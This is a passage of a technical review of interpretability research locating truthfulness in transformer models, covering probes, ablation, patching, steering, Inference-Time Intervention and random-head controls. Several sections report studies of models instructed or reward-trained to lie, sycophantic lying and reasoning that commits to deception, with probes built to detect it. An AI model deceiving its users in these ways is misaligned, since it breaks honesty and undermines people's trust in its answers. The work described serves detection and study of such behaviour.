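# Where truthfulness is located inside transformer language models: blocks, attention heads, neurons and finer parts

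## The parts of a transformer and how truthfulness is measured in them

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. They produce false statements as fluently as true ones, but a simple classifier can separate many true statements from false ones using only the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Researchers have tried to locate this difference within the model. Some have pointed to whole layers, others to a few dozen attention heads or a small number of scattered neurons.

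A localisation claim is a claim that particular parts of a model carry a property more than other parts do. Its value depends on its granularity (the size of the unit that researchers treat as one part), on what they labelled as truthful, and on what they did to the part in question.

### The residual stream

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and carries one running vector per token through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward block (also called the MLP or FFN) processes each position on its own. Neither block replaces the running vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it, so that one layer performs the update

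h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the residual stream entering layer l, a(l) is the attention block's contribution and f(l) is the feed-forward block's. The two blocks do not work from the same input. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, the attention block reads h(l), while the feed-forward block reads h(l) + a(l) and so already sees what attention has just added. Each block also rescales its input before using it, a step called normalisation. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, describe this arrangement for the family of open models that many localisation experiments use. The rescaling changes what a block reads and leaves the addition alone, though some models, Gemma-2 among them, normalise the block's output as well.

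Adding up the updates from all layers shows that the final vector equals the starting vector plus every a(l) and every f(l). Any linear measurement of the stream therefore divides exactly among the blocks, which makes the question of location tractable. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) checked the identity numerically in small models by recording a(l) and f(l) separately and comparing their sum with the actual change in the stream. The median relative error was about one part in ten million. The check needs 32-bit arithmetic because subtracting two large, nearly equal vectors at lower precision loses the small difference between them.

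However, the sum is a poor guide to a block's overall effect. A block in layer 5 adds its vector to the stream, and every later block reads the stream with that vector in it. The block may therefore have a large effect through later blocks even if its direct share of some final quantity is tiny.

### Heads, neurons and learned features

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head compares the current token position with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and returns a weighted mixture of information from them. The block's contribution a(l) is the sum of its heads' outputs. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) writes attention as this sum, with each head mapping the stream into a smaller space, mixing information across positions there, and mapping the result back to full length.

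The feed-forward block works by widening. It maps its input x to a much longer vector, transforms that vector coordinate by coordinate, and maps it back. LLaMA and most recent open models use a gated version, in which two matrices do the widening:

f = W_down(g ⊙ u), with g = SiLU(W_gate x) and u = W_up x

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones almost to zero. The vector g holds the gate activations and u the up activations, and each coordinate of this wide inner layer is a neuron. Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by the matching entry of the vector. The same formula therefore reads

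f = Σᵢ gᵢuᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the i-th column of W_down. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, base a search through single neurons on this rewriting. The vector vᵢ is the neuron's value vector (no relation to the "values" of attention). It stays the same for every input once training has ended, and only the number gᵢuᵢ, the neuron's activation, varies. That number can be negative, since uᵢ can take either sign, so one neuron can push the stream along vᵢ on one sentence and the opposite way on the next.

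Even the smallest LLaMA model, usually called LLaMA-7B, has a large number of units. Touvron and colleagues give it 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a stream of 4,096 numbers. They describe the inner width of the feed-forward block only as two thirds of four times the stream's width, which is about 10,923. *Performance Law of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the actual width as 11,008, the next multiple of 256. Everything in this table follows from the sizes of the matrices.

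| Unit | Number in LLaMA-7B | What one unit can add to the stream | Weights in one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | the sum of its two blocks | 202 million |
| Block | 64 | a vector in any direction | 67 million (attention) or 135 million (feed-forward) |
| Attention head | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | a vector within a fixed 128-dimensional subspace | 2.1 million |
| Neuron | 32 × 11,008 = 352,256 | a multiple of one fixed vector | 12,288 |

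The same rule applies to larger models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the inner width. By its figures, Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and an inner width of 28,672, which gives about 2.3 million neurons, compared with 5,120 attention heads.

Attention heads make up the attention blocks and neurons make up the feed-forward blocks, so neurons are not pieces of heads, even though they are smaller. Studies of heads and studies of neurons therefore examine different parts of the model, and neither can refine the other's results. Searches over smaller units also produce more false hits, because there are more units to test. If one useless unit in a hundred passed a test by accident, a search over the blocks in the table would turn up less than one false hit on average, a search over heads about ten, and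 a search over neurons about 3,500. Fine-grained searches therefore need fresh data to confirm what they find.

Some researchers also look for units that are not built into the architecture. On a common view, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The researcher chooses the size of this set. Zhang and colleagues say it is usually 16 to 128 times the width of the residual stream, which for a stream as wide as LLaMA-7B's would mean roughly 65,000 to 524,000 features at a single layer.

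### Five properties under one name

Papers about truthfulness attach their labels to different things, and at least five of them recur.

In the simplest case, the model reads a statement that is either true or false and does not have to answer anything. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give models complete sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and equations such as 37 + 15 = 52, and label each by whether it is correct.

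Other studies label whether the model's own answer is correct. Poulis and colleagues call this output-truth, to distinguish it from input-truth, the subject of their own work. The two can differ, since a model may answer a question wrongly and still have activations that mark the right answer as true when it reads it. Some experiments involve both. Li and colleagues train their classifiers on question-and-answer pairs that the model reads, then judge their method by the answers the model generates. The pairs come from *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. Li and colleagues stress that the benchmark covers only one aspect of truth-telling, the avoidance of common human misconceptions.

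In studies of lying on instruction, the prompt tells the model to answer falsely. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of hallucination as one minus the probability of a true answer under ordinary prompting. It defines the probability of lying as the same quantity when the model has a reason to lie and knows the true answer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise counts an untruth as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct answer. *Representations in Motion* (2026) uses hallucination as a negative control for lying, because both produce a false answer but only lying follows from an instruction.

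Fidelity to a supplied text differs from truth about the world. For example, a summary that repeats an error in its source is faithful to the source but false. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains classifiers to detect fidelity using RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts with their unsupported passages marked. The classifiers take a model's activations as input, and this model need not be the one that wrote the text.

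Finally, some experiments test whether a model recognizes that an entity does not exist. A question about an invented footballer's birthplace has no true answer, and the best reply is to say so. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) studies this kind of knowledge awareness. The label here applies to a name, not to a claim about it. An obscure real person may be just as unfamiliar to a model as an invented one, so an experiment with made-up names may detect only unfamiliarity.

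### Probes, AUC and the trouble with transfer

The commonest tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. It answers the question of whether information is readable at some place. Poulis and colleagues use a standard linear form:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the activation vector for one statement, μ is the average of h over the training statements, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the vector w, which serves as a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false content separate. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so h comes from the last token, the only one with access to the whole statement. A probe can also take the output of one block, one head or a set of neurons as its input. Li and colleagues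 train one probe for each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads.

Most studies score probes by AUC, the probability that a random true item scores above a random false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A value near 0 means the probe separates true items from false ones almost perfectly but ranks them backwards.

AUC needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", which is convenient but can hide poor results at a fixed cut-off. In *Grounding Probes*, the probe's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) at a cut-off of 0.5 falls to about 0.40 on two text-writing models that rarely hallucinate. The same probe's AUC is 0.894 on all the test texts together, but averages 0.859 over separate tasks. Unsupported passages are more frequent in some tasks and from some text-writing models than others, so a probe gets a higher AUC on the pooled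 data merely by detecting where a text came from. Chance-level AUC can also be higher than 0.5. When Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within sentence pairs and then selected the best layer, as in the real experiment, the average AUC was 0.588.

Probes trained on one of the five properties often fail on another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes transferred well between these kinds, but their AUC dropped to about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on prompts that ask for a dishonest speaker, so that true statements are the unexpected ones. A probe can also fail within a single property. Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B a probe for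 simple city statements works almost perfectly from layer 4, but at layers 4 to 10 it ranks false negated versions of those statements above true ones.

Researchers disagree about what failed transfer shows. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks mostly point in nearly perpendicular directions, and takes this as evidence against a universal geometry of truth. Ying and colleagues reject this inference because a single probe trained on all their data sets together did well on every one. A shared direction therefore existed, even though training on one set had failed to find it. They also object to comparing directions by the plain angle between them. Their activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, and the rest mostly add noise to the comparison. An angle weighted by how much the data vary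 predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the plain angle). Their argument that a shared direction exists seems the stronger one, but a probe fitted to one property may still not have found that direction.

A probe's training data can leave it unclear which property the probe measures. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations gets the same training labels for either property. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time, such a probe scored an AUC of 0.006 in rival conversations. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a below-chance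 score does not prove that a model has lost, hidden or inverted the truth. The second probe had about twice as much training data, however. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the result may reflect a retained copy of the input more than anything like belief.

### Projection, ablation, patching and steering

Even a perfect probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads, as Zhang and colleagues emphasize. It also does not show where the information came from, since a part may only pass along something that earlier parts computed.

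Projection onto a direction addresses the second gap. The researcher first finds a truth direction t in the residual stream and then takes the dot product of t with what each part adds. Because the update is a sum, the shares add up exactly:

t · h(l+1) = t · h(l) + t · a(l) + t · f(l)

Vicidomini compares a part's average share on true sentences with its average on false ones. A positive gap means that the part writes towards the true side of the direction, and a negative gap towards the false side. The same calculation works for neurons, each of which contributes gᵢuᵢ(t · vᵢ). Projection is a stricter test than a probe on the part's output, because the probe can use whichever direction works best there, even one that has little to do with t. Replacing t with the direction for an output word gives direct logit attribution, one of the standard methods combined in *MURANO* (2026), a software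 toolkit for such experiments. Both versions measure only the part's direct contribution.

To find out whether behaviour causally depends on a part, researchers have to interfere with the computation. In ablation, they remove the part's output, usually by setting it to zero or to an average, and measure what changes. Huan and colleagues did this with the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also has 1,024. They told the model to lie on questions it otherwise answers correctly more than 90 percent of the time, and searched step by step for the heads whose removal reduced the lying most. Removing 12 heads reduced false answers to the level of ordinary hallucination. Because the search selected heads for this effect, the result shows that removing a small set is enough to stop the lying in this setting, but not that the other heads play no part in it.

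Ablation results can mislead. A part may never output zero in normal use, so the damage from zeroing it can come from giving later blocks an unusual input. Ablating a part that matters can also have no effect if another part supplies the same information. Ablation also takes a lot of computation, because each unit needs its own run of the model. Testing every unit in LLaMA-7B on one prompt takes 64 runs for blocks and more than 350,000 for neurons, so researchers often shortlist small units first with measures that need less computation.

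Activation patching replaces a part's output with its output copied from a run on a different input. In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), one run used an honest prompt and the other a prompt to lie. When prompted to lie, the model gave the correct answer 2 percent of the time. Copying attention activations from the honest run at layers 19 to 23, over the last 25 token positions, raised this to 63 percent. A search within those layers found only 46 heads that made a difference, 0.9 percent of the model's heads. Patching from an honest run into a lying one tests whether the copied activations are enough to restore honesty, while ablation tests whether a behaviour survives without a part, so the two methods may identify different units.

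Steering tests whether a property can be changed at a given place in the model. During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of a vector to the activations, h ← h + λv, and observes the output. Li and colleagues do this inside selected heads, and Huan and colleagues do it in the residual stream at layers 10 to 15. A direction that a probe can read may not work for steering. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes detected hallucination above chance in models with more than a billion parameters, but steering along the probes' directions failed to produce factual output in any of the seven models tested. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general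 direction, which reads truth across all domains, lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test covered only factual knowledge, whereas the general direction also mixes in sycophancy.

Successfully steering a model by adding a vector at certain heads is also weak evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads. The vector enters the residual stream, which every later block takes as input, and steering at other heads might work equally well. Only a comparison with randomly chosen heads can show whether it does.

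## Probing and steering single attention heads: Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues introduced Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) in 2023, and it made the single attention head the usual unit in research on truthfulness. ITI first ranks a model's heads by how well a probe on each one separates true answers from false ones. Then, as the model generates text, ITI shifts the activations of the top-ranked heads in the direction associated with true answers. Researchers still use ITI almost unchanged as a baseline for newer steering methods, as in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026).

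### One probe for each head

Each question in TruthfulQA comes with several reference answers, on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false. Li and colleagues paired every question with each of its answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and ran LLaMA-7B on each pair. At the last token, they recorded the activation of each of the 1,024 heads, a vector of 128 numbers, just before the output projection, the matrix that maps it back to the length of the residual stream. The layer then sums the heads' outputs, and their separate contributions can't be recovered from the sum.

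A separate linear probe was then trained for each head on four fifths of the pairs, and the heads were ranked by their probes' accuracy on the remaining fifth.

The best head, the 18th in layer 14, reached 83.3 percent. In every layer many heads did no better than chance, and the strong ones were mostly in the early to middle layers. Luck alone would not produce a score this high, even among so many probes. The held-out fifth has about 1,180 pairs, so the luckiest of 1,024 uninformative heads should beat chance by only about five points. Chance is slightly higher than the 50 percent that Li and colleagues assume, because about 56 percent of the answers are false, and calling every answer false would be right that often.

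Even within one head, the difference between true and false lies along more than one direction. A second probe on the same head, constrained to be perpendicular to the first, still beat chance. The true and false activations also overlap heavily when plotted along these two directions.

Inference-Time Intervention reports in its introduction a gap of 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and generation accuracy, and takes this as a sign that the model holds information that does not reach its output. The gap is larger in the paper's later results, where the best probe is 83.3 percent accurate but only 31.6 percent of the answers LLaMA-7B writes are true. However, the model's task is harder than the probe's. The probe sorts finished answers into two classes, so random guessing would score 50 percent, while the model has to write its own answer to a question chosen because people get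 it wrong. About 18 points of the gap would therefore remain even if the probe guessed at random.

### Shifting the selected heads

For steering, ITI changes the attention block's contribution to the residual stream to

a(l) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(zⱼ + ασⱼθⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the activation of head j, and Qⱼ is that head's part of the output projection. The unit vector θⱼ gives a direction in the head's 128-dimensional space, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. The strength of the shift is set by α, which is the same for all heads. Only the K best-ranked heads get a shift, and θⱼ is zero for the others. The model applies the same shift at every token it generates.

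The term ασⱼθⱼ does not depend on the input, so the edit adds one fixed vector per layer, α Σⱼ Qⱼσⱼθⱼ, to the attention block's output. Li and colleagues point out that one can store this vector in the model as a bias, so steering takes almost no extra computation. ITI uses the heads to determine the vector, but because the vector is fixed, adding it directly to the residual stream between the attention block and the feed-forward block would produce exactly the same text.

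Li and colleagues tested combinations of K, the number of heads shifted, and α, the strength of the shift, on 81 questions, a tenth of the benchmark. They chose K = 48, which is fewer than 5 percent of the heads, and α = 15. As α increased, scores first rose and then fell.

They also compared several directions, tuning α separately for each. These included the probe's own direction, the mass mean shift (the vector from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones), and a direction found by Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses pairs of contrasting answers without labels showing which is true. The last column of the table gives the KL divergence, which measures how much the edit changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text.

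| Direction of the shift | Best α | True and informative (%) | True (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
| Probe | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
| Mass mean shift | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

The direction that classifies best does not steer best, and Li and colleagues conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the causal one. However, their comparison does not hold the size of the push constant. Because σ is measured along each direction, the same α gives a larger push along directions where activations vary more. The mass mean shift also changed the model's predictions more than four times as much as the probe direction did.

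The random directions hardly changed the model, so they are an easy control to beat. They also test only the choice of direction. A localisation claim requires a comparison with randomly chosen heads, which other researchers made only later.

### Effects on the answers

ITI's best-known result concerns Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. According to the abstract, ITI raised Alpaca's truthfulness from 32.5 to 65.1 percent, but these figures are the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The share of true answers alone rose from 32.7 to 66.6 percent.

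The benchmark multiplies the truth and informativeness scores because a model can get a perfect truth score by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Dividing the product by the truth score gives the share of informative answers. For Alpaca, this share fell only slightly, from about 99 to 98 percent. For Vicuna, another tuned version of LLaMA-7B, it fell from about 93 to 84 percent, while the share of true answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6 percent. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the intervention strength, α, and they leave the choice of strength to the user.

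On LLaMA-7B itself, with 5 percent of the questions available for fitting, ITI raised the combined score from 30.5 to 43.5 percent. Putting example questions and answers into the prompt did better, at 49.5 percent, and using both methods gave 51.4 percent. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 25.7 to 25.9 percent, so in this setting the shift affected what the model wrote far more than which of the listed answers it rated most probable.

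Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the written answers. When Li and colleagues checked the grades by hand, without knowing which answers came from the steered model, they found the truth grader slightly too generous. In an example from their appendix, the steered model was asked what happens if you step on cracks in the pavement. It answered that "you may break your leg", and the grader counted this as a change from false to true. Of 22 questions on superstitions, eight changed from false to true, none changed the other way and five stayed false. Results were weaker on the 17 weather questions, of which five changed from false to true, one changed the other way and ten stayed false.

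The shift also raised multiple-choice accuracy a little on other benchmarks without refitting, from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions (real queries to Google), from 89.6 to 91.1 percent on TriviaQA (trivia questions), and from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU (a broad test of school and university subjects).

Later measurements suggest that the doubling in Alpaca is at the upper end of what ITI can do. In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured Alpaca's combined score without steering at 40.7 percent, eight points above the original paper's figure. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied ITI to Llama-2-7B-Chat and had GPT-5.1 grade the answers. Truthfulness rose only from 56.4 to 57.6 percent, and informativeness from 25.6 to 27.8 percent. Both the model and the grader had changed, so the comparison does not show which accounts for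 the smaller effect.

### Whole heads, single coordinates or every head

Li and colleagues tested whether the head is the right size of unit within attention. They joined the activations of all 1,024 heads into one vector of 131,072 numbers and trained a single probe on it, which reached 84.4 percent accuracy, only 1.1 percentage points above the best single head. Either the heads largely repeat the same information, or the large probe could not use the rest because it had far more inputs than training examples.

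They then used this large probe to choose where to steer. One version shifted every head, and another shifted only the individual coordinates to which the probe gave the most weight, using the same number of coordinates as 48 heads contain. Shifting every head worked only at low strength and gave a combined score of 35.4 percent, compared with 39.2 percent for picking coordinates and 42.3 percent for picking whole heads. Picking coordinates produced the most true answers, 55.3 percent against 45.1 percent for whole heads, but only about 71 percent of its answers were informative, against 94 percent for whole heads. It also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising the loss from 2.16 to 4.01, compared with 2.41 for whole heads.

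The 3-point lead in the combined score is less certain than the damage to the text. An appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.0495 over repeated runs of ITI. This must be a fraction rather than percentage points, because one question in 817 is worth 0.12 points, so the standard deviation is about 5 points. There is also a reason to expect coordinates to do badly, since one could rotate the 128-dimensional space inside a head, and rotate the output projection to match, without changing what the model does. A single coordinate of a head therefore has no special meaning, unlike a neuron in the feed-forward block, where the nonlinear step acts on each coordinate separately.

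All of these comparisons are within attention. Li and colleagues chose heads because earlier methods had edited the residual stream after the feed-forward block, and working on heads let them leave the irrelevant ones alone. That is a reasonable way to limit side effects, but they did not probe or steer any feed-forward blocks. Their results therefore show that some heads separate true from false answers much better than others, but not that attention is a better place to look than the feed-forward blocks. A head in layer 14 may only be passing on what an earlier feed-forward block computed.

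The list of best heads also depends on where in the text the researcher records their activations. Chen and colleagues repeated the ranking on LLaMA-7B but cut each answer off at a random point and recorded the heads there instead of at the end, because a model writing an answer has only the part written so far. The two procedures shared 19 of their top 48 heads, or 39.6 percent. Random lists would share about two, so the overlap is more than chance would produce, but more than half of the selected heads changed with the token position. Steering the new selection with the mass mean shift gave a combined score of 63.2 percent, against 42.1 in their own rerun of ITI. The directions had changed along with the heads, so the gain cannot be credited to better heads alone.

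### Instructed lying in a larger model

*Localizing Lying in Llama*, also published in 2023, studied attention heads too, but focused on what happens when a model is told to lie. The researchers instructed Llama-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, either to be honest or to lie about whether a statement was true or false. To rule out ignorance as the cause of wrong answers, they used only statements that a much smaller model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answered correctly with a probability above 0.85.

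Under many of the prompts that told the model to lie, it was biased towards the word "False" whatever the statement was. This stopped when the researchers started its reply with a phrase such as "The statement is definitely". With the best prompts, the model's accuracy was above 95 percent when it was told to be honest and below 5 percent when it was told to lie.

They trained a probe on each head under one kind of prompt and tested it under the other. In the early and middle layers, many probes carried over well, some with 90 percent accuracy. After about layer 23, many dropped as low as 10 percent, so they still separated the statements but with the labels reversed. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates the truth and then negates it, around layers 19 to 23. But the later heads may simply represent the word the model is about to write, which would also reverse the labels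 because a lying model says "True" about false statements. The study does not establish whether the reversed signal represents truth, an intention to lie or the coming answer.

Patching layers 19 to 23 from the honest run had already restored many correct answers. To find which heads mattered, the researchers patched all but one of the 320 heads in those layers, leaving out a different head each time, and measured accuracy on 50 statements. Accuracy dropped when any one of 46 heads was left out, but with so few statements, a single changed answer was enough to count as a drop.

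Even so, patching the selected heads also worked on new data. On the full set of scientific facts, patching the 46 heads gave 83 percent correct answers, compared with 64 percent from patching all 320, which may be because some of the other heads work against the change. With the same pair of prompts, the 46 heads restored 72 percent accuracy on statements about companies but only 40 percent on inventions, where the honest model scored 81 percent. Other lying prompts gave results from about 30 percent to nearly 100 percent. The study reports no comparison with 46 heads drawn at random from the same layers.

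The effect also depends on patching many token positions. Patching the 46 heads at the last position alone gave only 8.8 percent correct answers on the scientific facts, compared with 4.4 percent without patching. Patching the last five positions gave 35 percent, and getting above 80 percent took about 20 positions. Locating where the model starts to lie would therefore require identifying positions as well as heads.

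Instructed lying is a different target from ITI's. In the patching experiment, the statement is the same in both runs and only the instruction differs. A head can therefore affect the result by carrying the instruction to lie, or some consequence of it, without carrying any information about whether the statement is true. The study distinguishes truthfulness, which means not asserting falsehoods, from honesty, which means not asserting what one does not believe, and its 46 heads relate to honesty.

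It also patched only attention, so it could not have found a contribution from the feed-forward blocks. Huan and colleagues did find one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set the feed-forward blocks to zero, five layers at a time, at the fixed marker tokens that a chat format places between the question and the reply. When the layers were among roughly the first 15, the model became much worse at lying and often told the truth instead.

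They then blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how information moves through the model. The marker tokens receive information from the subject of the question around layer 10 and from the words asking for a lie around layers 11 and 12. The last token receives the result around layer 13. On this account, the 12 heads whose removal stops the lying are part of a longer process that also involves feed-forward blocks.

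Other studies of lying also examine individual heads. *Representations in Motion* patched heads one at a time and found the strongest effects in layers 13 to 15. *The Point of No Return* (2026) studies models that reason at length before answering, and looks for the sentence in which the reasoning commits to deception. It ranks heads by attribution patching, which uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of swapping each head's activation, without a separate run for every head. It then steers at the top heads and compares the result with unsteered text and with steering along shuffled directions. Like ITI's random directions, this shuffling tests the choice of direction but not the choice of heads.

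### Pooling heads across many data sets

ITI selects its heads using one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and a probe that works there may have learned something peculiar to that benchmark. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA scored 82.3 percent on new questions from the same benchmark but averaged 54.4 percent on eight other data sets, where guessing would score 50 percent. Asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better, at 63.3 percent.

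They then looked for a single boundary between correct and incorrect text that would hold across tasks, which they call a universal truthfulness hyperplane. They gathered 49 data sets and kept eight for testing, all from kinds of task not used in training. They trained a preliminary probe for each of the 1,024 heads on the other 41 data sets combined. For each of these data sets, they selected the one or two heads whose probes did best on it. The final probe used the joined activations of all the selected heads. It reached about 70 percent on the unseen tasks, against 65 percent for asking the model. As few as ten examples per data set were enough, while adding more kinds of task generally helped. The best version reached 77 percent on Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer.

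This is evidence for a truth signal shared across tasks, but weaker evidence for a shared location. The procedure selects heads separately for each data set, up to 82 in all, and a probe that needs heads selected from many data sets is at least as consistent with a signal spread over many places as with one concentrated in a few.

Liu and colleagues also compared heads with the residual stream after whole layers, and probes on heads were at least 3 points more accurate. Some of that lead may come from having 1,024 places to choose from instead of 32. They did not test the output of feed-forward blocks, and they left steering to later work, so whether the model uses the signal they found remains open. (A later method, NoVo, does without probes and uses only the length of each head's output vector.)

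In a side experiment, they fine-tuned the model to judge whether text is correct and then applied the old probe to the new model without refitting it. The probe's accuracy rose by about 5 points. The direction they had found was still there after training, and it separated the examples more cleanly than before.

### Truthful heads within model families

Choi and colleagues asked whether the same heads remain linked to truthfulness when developers build new models from existing ones. They scored each head by the accuracy of a probe like ITI's, and compared a language model's scores with those of versions that others had extended to handle images. Their labels mark fidelity to a supplied text or picture rather than truth about the world.

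Probe scores from related models correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 when the models were probed with the same data. For Vicuna-7B and two image-reading models built from it, the correlation was still 0.51 to 0.64 when the data sets also differed. Between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B, it was only 0.04 to 0.08. The attention weights showed a similar pattern, with an average difference of about 0.03 between Vicuna-7B and its descendants, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B.

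The result within families is solid and practical, since a ranking made once can serve for several later models. The contrast with Mistral-7B is weaker evidence than it seems, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. Head 5 in one model has no reason to correspond to head 5 in a separately trained model, so two models could have equally specialised heads and still show a low correlation. Choi and colleagues found a hint of shared structure when they rotated one model's probe directions to match the other's, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31. Part of this gain may come from the fitting, because the rotation uses the second model's own probes.

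The units may also not be heads. According to the appendix, Choi and colleagues took the activations after the output projection and cut the resulting vector into pieces of 128 numbers, one for each head. The layer has already added its heads together by then, so every piece mixes all of them. If the description matches the code, the scores belong to slices of the attention block's output. Inheritance would still make sense, because further training mostly preserves the coordinates of the residual stream, but the finding would be about coordinates rather than heads.

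They also used the scores for steering, with a method called TruthProbe that multiplies each unit's output by a factor slightly above or below 1, depending on its score. On POPE, which tests whether a model correctly reports which objects are in a picture, the effects were mostly within about a point. The image model LLaVA-NeXT rose from 87.7 to 88.3 percent accuracy, while LLaVA-1.5 fell from 86.9 to 86.7. Random factors gave lower accuracy, 87.1 percent for LLaVA-NeXT and 86.1 for LLaVA-1.5. But the random factors ranged from 0 to 2, so some units were nearly switched off and others nearly doubled, whereas TruthProbe's factors on this test stayed between 1 and 1.3. Random changes of that size could do more harm whichever units they were applied to, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scores themselves helped.

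## The same edit at random heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) compared the selected heads with randomly chosen ones, which ITI had not done. It used Alpaca-7B, the model behind ITI's best-known result. Applying ITI's shift to the selected heads worked much better than applying it to random heads. But when Wang and Veitch replaced the shift with a trained edit, random heads often did just as well.

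### The original shift

They ranked the heads with probes like ITI's, on examples containing a question, an answer and a second, unrelated question. They shifted the top 16 heads (Li and colleagues chose 48 for LLaMA-7B). For comparison, they made 16 random draws of 16 heads each. For each draw, they computed the heads' shifts in the same way and tried a range of strengths.

Editing the selected heads gave a much higher combined score for truth and informativeness than making the same edit at random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

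This is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the shift. A probe does well on a head when true and false answers produce clearly different activations there, and the shift follows that difference. Where the probe does poorly, the difference is mostly noise, so shifting activations along it achieves little. The edit may therefore fail at random heads because they have no role in truthfulness, or only because the method produces a bad shift there.

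### Finding the best edit at a given place

To separate the two explanations, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit that each set of heads allows and compared those. Their data already contained true and false answers to the same questions, which is the format that preference training uses. They chose a method called IPO (identity preference optimization), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Training makes the true answer more probable relative to the false one, but only up to a set margin over the original model. It minimises

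Σᵢ [ log( (π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)) / (π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ a true answer, yᵢ⁻ a false one, π₀ the original model's probability and π the edited model's. (Wang and Veitch print "argmax" in front of this sum, which must be a slip. *Explicit Preference Optimization* and other descriptions of IPO minimise it.) They tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, so at the target the odds of the true answer over the false one grow by a factor of between 148 and 2.7. The square penalises overshooting as well as falling short, which should limit damage to everything else the model does.

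Wang and Veitch first trained the output projections of all 32 layers with LoRA, which leaves each weight matrix unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to it. The tuned model was nearly perfect on both truth and informativeness, far ahead of ITI, and they treated its performance as the best any edit could reach.

The correction has rank 1, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row, and this makes it possible to confine it to chosen heads. Let z be the 4,096 numbers that join the activations of a layer's heads, and Q the output projection, so that the attention block adds Qz to the residual stream. With a column d and a row cᵀ, the corrected block adds

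(Q + dcᵀ)z = Qz + (c · z)d

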